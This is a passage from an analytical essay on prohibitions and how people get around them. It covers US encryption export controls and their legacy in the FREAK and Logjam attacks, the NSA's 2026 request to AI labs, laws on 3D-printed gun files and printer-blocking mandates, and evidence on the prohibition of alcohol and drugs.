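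Companies outside the United States were building the products that American companies could not export. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 of them from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain led with 139, followed by Germany with 104. Hoffman and colleagues judged the average quality comparable with that of American products. Their example of lost business is Brokat, a German company that began by selling German banks stronger encryption than Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers offered them. Brokat gained half the European market for internet banking software. Some foreign sellers also advertised that American products came with red tape and weak keys.

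Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The survey also counted products, which is little evidence of how many people used them. Hoffman and colleagues could confirm strong ciphers in at least 167 of the 805 products, or about a fifth. They also describe a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than advertised. These findings are compatible because anyone determined to get strong encryption could find a foreign product, while most people went on using whatever came with American software.

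The controls pushed encryption work on free software abroad even faster. When Netscape published its browser's source code in March 1998, it removed the encryption to comply with the rules. Programmers in Australia, who needed no American licence, put strong encryption back within a day. They used a library written by Australians that later became OpenSSL, which came to secure a large share of the world's websites.

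The argument that 56-bit keys were a safe compromise lasted until July 1998. A year earlier, thousands of volunteers had needed months to find one DES key with their pooled computers, and officials had cited the effort as evidence that the cipher was hard to break. EFF then built a single machine for less than $250,000. It found a key in 56 hours after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. Two months later, the administration allowed companies to export 56-bit products without plans for key recovery.

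### The January 2000 rule

In September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift controls on most encryption exports. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this into effect on 14 January 2000. The rule removed the limit on key length for almost every private buyer, but it set different rules for code, products and customers.

| What the exporter sent | Who could receive it | Conditions |
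|---|---|---|
| Public source code that others could use commercially without paying a royalty | Anyone, through open posting online | Send the bureau the web address or a copy by the time of export; no review |
| Public source code under a paid commercial licence | Any user | The same notice; no review |
| Retail products of any key length | Any user, including governments | Technical review before export |
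| Other finished products of any key length | Individuals, companies and other private users | Technical review before export, and reports afterwards for some products |
| Other finished products | Foreign governments | An individual licence |

A company could start exporting to private users 30 days after it submitted a complete request for review, unless the bureau objected. Whether a product counted as retail depended on its functions, sales volume and distribution, and on how easily the buyer could modify it. Sales of specialised equipment to foreign governments, the exports that interested the NSA most, still needed permission.

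Encryption exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained banned, as did exports to their nationals and anyone else under US sanctions. The embargoes on Serbia and Taliban-held Afghanistan also continued. The bureau had to reconcile these bans with open websites, which Cubans could also read. It decided that posting code for anyone to download did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country. An American who emailed the same file to a customer in Havana would still have committed an offence.

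For published code, the government now required a notice instead of a permit. The notice told it where the code was but gave it no power to stop the release. In 2011, a decade after the permit requirement ended, the bureau's successor dropped most free, publicly downloadable encryption programs from its jurisdiction. Visual Compliance's *publicly available mass market encryption software* reproduces the agency's reasoning that such software is "available for download by any end user without restriction".

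### Access without a ban

The government still wanted to read messages, so it turned to intermediaries that handled them unencrypted. A 1994 law already required telephone companies to build their networks so that police could tap them. In the 2000s email and social media companies held most of their users' messages in readable form. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed that the NSA collected data from such companies under court-approved programmes. His documents also described a project costing about $250 million a year to influence commercial products and make them easier to exploit.

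Investigators also learned to break into the devices at either end of a conversation. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California, then withdrew the request after paying a contractor to unlock it, reportedly for about $900,000. One hack can expose many people if they use the same service. French police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, in 2020, and by 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests.

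The export controls seem to have served the state's aims on police wiretaps for a long time. The US federal courts have published figures on encrypted wiretaps since 2001, and investigators first reported in 2012 that encryption had kept them from reading some of them. In 2016 they failed to decrypt 101 out of 3,168 authorised wiretaps, about 3 per cent. The figures understate the problem, because investigators have little reason to seek a warrant for messages they know they can't read. Messaging services also encrypted much more by default from 2014 onwards, and the FBI has complained about it ever since.

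The government's access to communications through intermediaries also created targets for other countries. In 2024 US officials found that hackers working for China had broken into American telephone networks, including systems that carriers used for court-ordered wiretaps. The US cybersecurity agency then advised senior officials to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the company carrying the messages cannot read. The government's fallback had given it years of useful access, but it depended on a weakness that other countries could also exploit.

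### FREAK and Logjam

The export limits did damage long after they ended. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s, American servers had to support export-grade methods as well as strong ones so that foreign browsers could connect. Most people forgot about the export-grade methods after 2000, but many servers kept supporting them.

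In March 2015 researchers announced the FREAK attack. An attacker on the same network altered the browser's opening messages to the server so that they requested export-grade encryption. Some browsers, including Apple's Safari and the one on many Android phones, had a bug that made them accept the server's weak reply. That reply used a 512-bit RSA key, the longest that the export rules had allowed for this purpose. (RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys in the earlier table, because an attacker factors a large number instead of guessing the key.) By 2015 anyone could factor such a key in under a day by renting about $100 of computing time. The researchers found that 26.3 per cent of all secure web servers were vulnerable, and 36.7 per cent of those with certificates that browsers trusted.

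The NSA's own website was among those open to FREAK when researchers announced it. Two months later another team described Logjam, which used the same kind of downgrade against a different way of agreeing on keys. The fault was in the protocol itself, so browsers without bugs were exposed as well. Logjam affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular domains. Most of the vulnerable servers shared the same 512-bit number, so after a week of preparation the team could break each later connection to them in about a minute.

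Nobody knows how often criminals or spies used either flaw, and software makers fixed both quickly once they were public. Still, the export rules created a real risk that nobody accounted for in the 1990s. A weakness built into a standard to comply with a temporary rule stays in the software until someone removes it, and no one had a clear duty to remove it.

### What the controls may have achieved

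The controls failed to keep strong encryption from people who looked for it. But the NSA could consider them a success if they kept it out of the products that most people used. Netscape, Microsoft and Lotus had offices, customers and export departments, so they complied. According to the 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general software. The study's concern was lost sales, but weaker security would benefit an agency that listens to foreign communications.

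The web was slow to adopt encryption. As recently as 2014, Firefox users loaded only about 30 per cent of pages over secure connections, and WhatsApp did not finish encrypting all its messages end to end until 2016. The controls can't explain all of that delay, because they had largely ended by then. Secure connections also cost website owners money and slowed their servers, many companies earned their income from reading users' data, and the big providers moved quickly only after Snowden's disclosures. The controls probably held back default encryption for several years in the 1990s and had a small effect after 2000, mostly through the habits and old software they left behind. Several years of readable messages from around the world may have justified the controls for an intelligence agency, but they harmed American software companies and their customers.

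### The NSA's request in 2026

In late 2026 the NSA turned to encryption again, this time to limit research into breaking it. On 2 December it urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, after AI companies privately reported weaknesses in some current systems. The next day the *New York Times* reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also asked them to limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with it.

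The companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that does not mention a pause. Researchers at each company had independently found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping customers develop new attacks, and they plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. They describe no immediate threat to the public.

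A later Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two unnamed people. It put Google among the companies that had paused and dated Anthropic's pause to October. It also reported that the agency was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them, but judged that a clearance requirement would be the strictest US restriction on cryptography since the 1990s. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).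 The June export order that led Anthropic to switch off two models was public, whereas this arrangement seems to rest on private requests.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, responded to the reports on 4 December in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a dangerous finding, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried and failed to break it, and that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though most cryptographers would make the same argument about open testing.

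The experience of the 1990s supports her on containment. Export controls bound American companies but did not stop programmers in Switzerland, Australia or New Zealand. Those controls were meant to keep a defence from foreigners indefinitely, while a pause in 2026 would be meant to keep an attack secret until people had replaced the vulnerable systems, so even a short delay could help. A pause would also stop the most capable laboratories from finding out what else is broken. The value of a delay depends on how soon someone else makes the same discoveries. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, Anthropic and OpenAI may finish their own migration in time, but banks, hospitals and governments with decades of old software almost certainly will not.

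## 3D-printed gun files

The United States stopped requiring permits for published encryption code in 2000, but its arms export law still covered guns and the technical data for making them. A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design, usually in plastic, so anyone with a printer and a gun's design file can try to make the gun. On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by law student Cody Wilson, posted the design of a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator.

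### The Liberator

Three days later the State Department demanded that Wilson remove the design and those of nine gun components. *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* explains that the department treated the files as technical data about weapons on the munitions list, which had once covered encryption. Sharing the files publicly could therefore be an illegal export. Wilson complied, but he told Popular Science (2013), "I mean, we win." By the time he removed the files, people had downloaded the Liberator more than 100,000 times, many of them through Mega, a file host in New Zealand.

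The files had reached The Pirate Bay by 10 May, according to *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay* (Macpherson, 2013). Smithsonian Magazine reported that the site's operators boasted they had never removed a file under outside pressure in almost ten years. The State Department's letter worked on Wilson, who could be found and had a lot to lose, but a Swede with a copy had broken no American law and received no letter.

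### The settlement and the 2020 rule

In 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the State Department. They argued that the files were speech, as the encryption plaintiffs had argued about code. The trial judge refused to suspend the export rule while the case continued, and in 2016 an appeals court in New Orleans agreed, two to one. By then, copies of the Liberator had been online for three years, but the majority reasoned that wrongly suspending the rule would put files online permanently, while wrongly keeping it would only delay the plaintiffs.

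In the summer of 2018, the government settled the case, agreeing to let Defense Distributed publish its files and to pay about $40,000 of its legal costs. States led by Washington sued to stop the release. On 31 July, the day before the planned relaunch, a federal judge in Seattle issued a restraining order. Gun-rights activists immediately posted the files on another website, according to Fortune (2018). The judge extended the order in August, and Defense Distributed spent the autumn mailing the files to customers on USB drives.

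In January 2020 the Trump administration moved most commercial guns from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's, which has looser controls. Commerce does not normally control published information, but it added an exception for guns. Anyone who posts a file online needs a licence if the file is ready to load into a printer or other machine to make a gun or its main regulated part.

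The states sued again because they preferred the State Department's stricter list. A judge blocked the transfer of the gun files from that list in March 2020, and an appeals court lifted the order in 2021, ruling that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. Defense Distributed now sends its files by encrypted transfer and refuses people abroad. The rules have changed how one company behaves, but anyone it refuses can look for a copy elsewhere.

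### New Jersey's ban on sharing files

In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that can program a printer to make a gun or gun component. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged the law, and the parties spent years arguing over which court should hear the case. In 2022, an appeals court in New Orleans ruled that a Texas judge had been wrong to send the case to New Jersey and asked for it back, but the New Jersey judge declined to return it.

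The federal appeals court that covers New Jersey ruled for the state in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* on 12 February 2026. Krause (2026), writing for a unanimous panel, explains that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not code that only makes a machine do something. Anyone relying on the First Amendment must show that the code has an expressive use. Defense Distributed had listed many kinds of file in its complaint, including plain-text documents about gun laws, without identifying which ones were ready for a printer, and had refused the trial judge's invitation to add details. The appeals court therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether any particular gun file is speech. It also found that the plaintiffs could not sue under the Second Amendment, because none claimed to have tried to print a gun and failed.

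Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, without requiring further proof. New Jersey first declined to respond, but filed a response on 25 November after the justices requested one, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). A win for New Jersey would let states punish publishers they can identify, but it would do little about anonymous uploads.

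### Kits and the VanDerStok ruling

While courts heard cases about gun files, most untraceable guns came from kits bought online. American law requires manufacturers to put a serial number on a gun's frame or receiver, the part that legally counts as the firearm. Polymer80 and other companies sold kits in which that part was unfinished, which they claimed meant it was not yet a firearm. Buyers could get a "ghost gun", a gun with no serial number, without a background check.

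In August 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) began treating most of these kits as firearms. Sellers needed a federal licence and had to add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. Kit makers and gun owners sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people often use the name of a finished object for an unfinished one when its purpose is obvious, as when someone says they bought a table from IKEA that still needs assembling. The challengers had attacked the whole rule, so the government had to show only that it could lawfully apply to some kits. The court left harder cases involving less complete products for later.

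The ruling does not address gun files. Farrar points out in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that it leaves open whether a gun file is closer to speech or to a gun part. A person who prints a gun from plain plastic doesn't buy a kit, so the rule has no seller to regulate.

### What happened to the number of untraceable guns

The main national figures come from ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, which counts the untraceable guns that police recovered and reported for tracing. Its totals include conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. The last column below excludes them for the years when ATF counted them separately.

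| Year | All untraceable guns and devices | Change on previous year | Conversion devices | Without conversion devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | | | |
| 2018 | 2,648 | +63% | | |
| 2019 | 5,926 | +124% | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | +44% | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | +127% | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | +41% | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | +1% | 5,816 | 21,674 |

Growth almost stopped in 2023, the first full year of the kit rule. Excluding conversion devices, the count fell by 11 per cent. Police were also getting better at recognising and reporting untraceable guns, which should have raised the count, so the real fall may have been larger.

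Local figures mostly agree. California's recoveries fell more than 23 per cent between 2021 and 2023, much faster than those of other crime guns, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence. Recoveries in the state fell 17 per cent in 2025 and were 37 per cent lower than in 2021, according to state figures in Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). Together, these figures imply that recoveries barely changed in 2024. New York City's count fell from 436 in 2022 to 400 in 2023. But Chicago police kept recovering about 400 a year despite a 2022 state law, the Chicago Tribune (2025) found.

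The federal rule probably caused part of the fall, but nobody can say how much. California tightened its own law in the same year, cities and states sued the kit makers, and gun crime was falling across the country. Compliance was also patchy, as The Trace (2025) found at least four of 12 online shops known for selling kits still offering them. The clearest result was at Polymer80, the biggest supplier. Lawsuits and state bans helped push it out of business in 2024, and recoveries of its guns fell 43 per cent between 2022 and 2024, according to Everytown, which campaigns for gun control. One company with a known address had supplied a large part of the market, so regulators and litigants could shut it down.

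### Why printed guns stayed a minority

ATF's annual totals do not separate printed guns from kit guns. The best available count comes from police data that Everytown collected in 20 cities, where recoveries of printed guns rose from 32 in 2020 to 325 in 2024. WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) describes the wider dataset, which covers nearly 350,000 crime guns from more than 50 cities over five years, or about 70,000 a year. Even if the 20 cities recovered only a quarter of those guns, printed guns would have made up less than 2 per cent of the 20 cities' total in 2024.

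Weingarten (2025), a gun-rights writer, calculates in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces* that untraceable guns of every kind made up 5.4 per cent of the guns ATF traced in 2023. Only about one trace in ten follows a violent crime, according to Asher (2026) in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*.

The printed share is small but growing, especially in places with strict gun laws. New York City police recovered 33 printed guns in 2023 and 123 in 2024, according to Briefly. Seizures of all ghost guns there in the period to 10 August fell from 304 in 2024 to 168 in 2025, then rose to 199 in 2026, about 6 per cent of all guns seized. Police said printed guns were still increasing (Kriegstein 2026, *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*). People seem to be switching from kits to printers, though some of the rise in printed guns recovered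 must come from officers learning to recognise them.

Copying the file costs nothing, but using it takes a printer, time and some skill. The result can be worse than a factory-made gun, whereas a pirated song sounds as good as a bought one. A gun made entirely of printed parts would probably fail after a few shots, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge*. The article quotes two former ATF officials who disagree about the threat. One said he rarely came across fully printed guns and that most ghost guns came from kits, while the other thought some printed components were becoming more viable.

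The need for ammunition also limits the use of printed guns, since a downloaded file does not supply it. This limit is weaker in most American states, where people can buy ammunition without a background check, than in Britain, where most ammunition requires a police certificate.

The main reason is probably that American criminals have easier ways to get a gun. The median time between a gun's last known legal sale and its recovery by police fell from 4.2 years in 2017 to 2.9 years in 2023, which the Justice Department treats as a sign of more trafficking. Glock pistols made up 24 per cent of the crime guns in Everytown's 2024 figures. Someone who can buy a stolen or trafficked Glock has little reason to print a pistol. In Becker's terms, the benefit B of breaking the rule is low for most people, even though the chance of being caught with a file is close to zero.

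Printing matters most to people who cannot get a gun in the usual ways. ATF describes a Wisconsin man with a felony conviction who made guns in his basement and traded some for methamphetamine. Investigators found several printers there and a plastic pistol that an airport metal detector did not pick up. He received 46 months in prison under laws that already banned him from having any gun. Police say the man who killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in New York in 2024 probably used a printed gun. That case drew far more attention than statistics on printed guns would have.

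### The state laws of 2026

As kits became harder to buy, state legislators turned to other targets. Eleven states already generally prohibited printed guns, and six more required serial numbers on them, according to an Everytown count in Lieb (2026), *First-of-its-kind law in New York*. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* describes new laws in six states, and California followed in September.

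| State | What the 2026 law restricts |
|---|---|
| Maine | Selling guns without serial numbers; privately made guns must have them |
| Virginia | Making, selling or possessing guns without serial numbers, including unfinished frames |
| Colorado | Using printers to make guns, unfinished parts, large magazines and rapid-fire devices |
| Washington | Using printers or computer-controlled mills to make certain guns, and the files for them |
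| New Jersey | Possessing gun files without a licence |
| New York | Sharing gun files without licences; selling printers that cannot refuse gun parts |
| California | Selling printers that cannot refuse gun parts, if a standards body first shows that such refusal is feasible |

New York and California are the first states to regulate 3D printers themselves, much as chip controls regulate the hardware that runs AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May. Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), a printer must not start any job until an algorithm has checked that the file would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The requirement also covers machines that cut objects out of solid material. The state may keep a library of gun designs, including scans of seized guns, and share it with printer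 makers to help them develop the checks. No one with access may pass the designs on.

The ban on selling ordinary printers would take effect around the summer of 2029 if everyone used the full time allowed. The state has 90 days from the law's effective date, in the summer of 2026, to convene a working group of experts, who then have a year to recommend standards. Officials have nine months after that to write the rules, and the sales ban starts a year later. If the experts conclude that blocking is not technologically feasible, officials need not write any rules until the experts change their minds.

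Under New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the attorney general can ask a court to stop illegal sales, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. The civil penalty of $5,000 per product applies to a "gun industry member", a term defined in another statute, so it may not cover every printer maker. Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences can buy an unblocked printer with the attorney general's permission.

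### Can a printer recognise a gun part?

The algorithm would compare the shape of each submitted design with the library and reject close matches. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compares it to a phone app that identifies plants from photographs. Physna, an Ohio company that develops software for comparing shapes and presumably has a financial interest in its adoption, told Lieb that the technology is ready.

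EFF objects that harmless pipes and wall hooks can resemble gun parts, and that sending designs to a remote service for checking would expose people's private work. Even a very accurate algorithm could block far more harmless objects than gun parts, because so few print jobs involve guns. Suppose New Yorkers print 10 million objects a year and 100 of them are gun parts. An algorithm that catches 95 per cent of gun parts and wrongly rejects one harmless object in 1,000 would stop 95 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects, or roughly 105 for every gun part. A stricter algorithm would catch more gun parts that someone had altered slightly, but it would also block more hooks and pipes.

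People can also get around the check. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere. His association supports the New York and California legislation, but he told Lieb that "it's not going to work". Critics in *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* say many printers run on open-source software that their owners can replace. New York's ban covers only new sales and deliveries, and the world already has more than 3 million printers, some costing only a few hundred dollars. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* quotes a critic who would rather prosecute people who make illegal things than regulate people who own tools.

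According to Farrar, supporters are betting that the inconvenience of a printer check will put off most would-be makers. The British blocks on pirate sites give this some support, because blocking dozens of sites at once worked where blocking one had not. A printer check would be comparably broad only if most printers within easy reach had it, which would take years as people replaced old machines. Early on, it would probably stop some teenagers and other casual users but hardly any traffickers, who can keep an old printer or buy one in another state.

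### The fate of California's AB 2047

California's bill began as the stricter of the two. The 15 June version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), would have banned the sale of any printer that lacked blocking technology or was missing from a state list of printers whose makers had vouched for that technology. The state's Department of Justice would have written the performance standards itself. According to an earlier summary, the bill would also have made it a crime to disable the technology.

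Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 26 September. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) has no state list and no new crime, and it makes the duty depend on ASTM International, a private body that publishes technical standards. From July 2027 the department must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard showing that blocking technology is feasible. If it has, the department gets up to two years to issue its own requirements, and the sales ban follows a year after that. Even if ASTM publishes a standard before the first check, ordinary printers could stay on sale until mid-2030. Existing printers are exempt, according to Udinmwen's *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026).

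Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, calls the law "effectively neutered" because he believes that reliable detection is impossible and that ASTM will never publish a standard. That is too confident, since a standard could accept a fair number of errors and still satisfy the statute. But ASTM's committees include many people from industry, so companies that would have to comply may help decide whether the duty ever begins. The law also sets ASTM no deadline, and the department can stop checking if ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029.

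## Drug and alcohol prohibition

Governments have banned alcohol and drugs for more than a century, so these bans have a much longer enforcement record than any rule about files. The police also have physical goods to seize. The trade has continued anyway, and economists can track it through prices, purity and hospital admissions.

### Alcohol, 1920 to 1933

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks from January 1920, though not drinking them. The ban lasted until December 1933, but enforcement weakened long before that. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923 and left enforcement to the federal government, which never had more than about 3,000 agents for a country of over 100 million people. In 1929 Congress raised the maximum prison sentence for a first offence from six months to five years, but the states ratified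 repeal less than five years later.

Bootleggers published no sales figures, so economists have to infer how much people drank. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used figures that rise and fall with drinking, such as deaths from cirrhosis, deaths from alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. For years with known consumption, they estimated how each figure moved with it. In its simplest form the relation is

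A = a + b × C,

where A is the death or arrest rate, C is alcohol consumption per person, a is the rate that would remain if nobody drank, and b is the effect of each extra unit of drinking. For the Prohibition years A is known, so C = (A − a) / b. Suppose cirrhosis killed 4 people in 100,000 when nobody drank, and 5 more for every gallon of pure alcohol per head. A death rate of 9 would then imply one gallon a head.

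By one estimate, alcohol consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to between 60 and 70 per cent within several years. It was still at almost that level just after repeal, and took roughly another decade to recover fully.

The method assumes that a and b did not change during the ban, which is doubtful. Badly made liquor killed more people per drink, so deaths from alcoholism may overstate consumption. Arrests for drunkenness also depend on how hard the police look. Cirrhosis deaths can understate a rebound in drinking, because they fall soon after heavy drinkers stop but the disease takes years to develop.

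It is also unclear how much of the first fall came from the ban, because many states had gone dry before 1920 and the federal government had restricted brewing and distilling during the First World War. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. But Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that state bans had done very little while the national ban lowered cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 per cent. The later result is more persuasive because it goes against the politics of Miron, a well-known advocate of legalising drugs.

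The ban also changed what people drank. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* uses prices collected by Irving Fisher, an economist who supported Prohibition. Beer rose by more than 700 per cent and spirits by only 270 per cent. A smuggler has to hide much less liquid to deliver the same amount of alcohol as whiskey, so whiskey became relatively cheap. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes drug bans, but the reasoning is sound, and it helps explain why later drug markets moved towards stronger products. (Miron, by contrast, suspects that alcohol prices rose rather little, because bootleggers paid no taxes and ignored regulations.)

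### When police arrest a supplier

A dealer wants extra pay for the risk of prison, and customers provide it. In the terms of Becker's model, a dealer who sells N doses a year has to add about

(p × F) / N

to the price of each one. If the dealer has a one-in-ten chance of a sentence that he would pay $100,000 to avoid, p × F is $10,000 a year, and at 5,000 doses that adds $2 a dose. This is how a ban can reduce drug use even when the police catch few people. It is also why arrests rarely shrink the market for long, because the extra $2 attracts someone else as soon as a dealer goes to prison.

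The United States tested this by raising both p and F for decades. The Sentencing Project, which campaigns for shorter sentences, counted about 41,000 people in American prisons and jails for drug offences in 1980 and about 431,000 in 2019. Over the same period the street price of cocaine, adjusted for inflation and purity, fell by well over half. If imprisonment had made cocaine scarcer, its price should have risen. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* similarly reports no sign that arresting dealers or seizing drugs has a long-term effect on supply.

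Targeting a chokepoint in the supply chain can do more, at least for a while. In mid-1995 the US government closed two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the main ingredients for the country's methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) examines the effects.

| Measure | Change after the closures | Time to return to about the old level |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | 4 months |
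| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50 per cent | 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35 per cent | 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50 per cent | 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 per cent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price recovered much sooner than the purity, so for more than a year buyers paid the old price for a weaker drug. Hospital admissions were lower for eighteen months, a benefit few police operations have matched, but producers found other sources of the ingredients.

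States tried again in 2004 by limiting how much of certain methamphetamine ingredients shoppers could buy, and Congress followed a year later. Police had seized more than 10,000 small home laboratories in 2003, according to WAMC's *Mexican Ice Replaces Home-Cooked Meth in U.S* (2007). After the limits, seizures fell 55 per cent in Missouri and 88 per cent in Nebraska. In statistical analysis, the laws reduced the number of laboratories by an average of 36 per cent, with no detectable change in methamphetamine use. Mexican producers had taken over the home laboratories' customers. The laws were still worthwhile because they spared many families and neighbours from toxic fumes and explosions.

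Researchers still disagree about how well controls on drug ingredients work. Some studies of North American rules report effects on methamphetamine, heroin and cocaine that lasted several years. Other researchers regard every shortage as temporary and often can't say what caused it.

### The UK's blanket ban

Suppliers can also get around a ban by changing the product. From the late 2000s, British shops sold "legal highs", new compounds that imitated cannabis, ecstasy or other banned drugs but were not themselves controlled. Each time ministers banned one, chemists produced another. Parliament tried to end this with the Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since 26 May 2016, which bans the supply of any substance that affects the mind, with exceptions such as alcohol, tobacco and medicines. Possession stayed legal outside prisons.

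The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that the ban was very effective at stopping businesses from selling psychoactive substances. Police identified 332 shops that had stopped selling them. Before the ban, investigators knew of 104 British websites that sold them on the ordinary web, and most closed or dropped the products voluntarily. Seventeen said they had moved to other EU countries. Of the 19 that carried on, the authorities suspended the seven with ".co.uk" addresses but had no power over the other 12. By August 2017, only three of the 12 were still active.

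Street dealers took over much of the trade. In Manchester they appeared almost at once, often near the shops that had stopped selling. Charity workers reported that the price of a gram of synthetic cannabis had risen from £7 to £12 in three years. Use of the banned drugs among people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales fell from 0.7 per cent (about 244,000 people) in the year before the ban to 0.4 per cent (about 143,000) in the year after, and stayed there. Among those aged 16 to 24 it fell by more than half.

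The fall came almost entirely from people who also took other illegal drugs. People who avoided illegal drugs barely changed their behaviour, so respect for the new law probably explains little of the fall. The Home Office attributes it mainly to higher prices and to sellers being harder to find. The British blocks on pirate sites worked in a similar way, by making piracy less convenient.

The ban did less for the heaviest users. Use in prisons continued or increased, and results among homeless people varied by town. In *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), Transform, which campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, calls the review an admission of failure and stresses the move to street dealers. The Home Office concluded that most of the main aims had been met. Both readings fit the figures, because casual users gave up and dependent users changed suppliers.

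The ban also failed to stop new compounds from appearing. Government laboratories found eight in 2015/16 and eight more in 2016/17, though they tested only a selection of samples. Makers had little reason to stop, since they sell worldwide and Britain is only one market. More recent compounds are more dangerous. Laboratories have detected 95 new synthetic opioids in Europe since 2009, seven of them in 2025. In England and Wales, deaths linked to nitazenes, one family of these drugs, almost quadrupled in a year to 195 in 2024, according to Modern Ghana's *Europe faces growing threat from synthetic opioids and new drugs, report warns*.

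### Portugal

Portugal, Oregon and many other American states eventually relaxed their bans, but they did so at different points between the maker and the user.

| Place | Possession for personal use | Sale |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, since 2001 | All drugs: a hearing before a commission, which can refer people to treatment or impose penalties | Still a crime |
| Oregon under Measure 110, February 2021 to August 2024 | All drugs except cannabis, which was already legal there: a $100 fine, waived for people who called a health line | Still a crime |
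| States with legal cannabis | Cannabis only: legal for adults up to a set amount | Legal for licensed businesses |

Portugal had a severe heroin problem in the 1990s. It then passed a law that treated anyone caught with up to about ten days' supply as a health case. According to *Non-medical cannabis use*, the police send that person to a local panel, called a Dissuasion Commission, within 72 hours. The government expanded treatment at the same time, which makes the law's effect hard to isolate.

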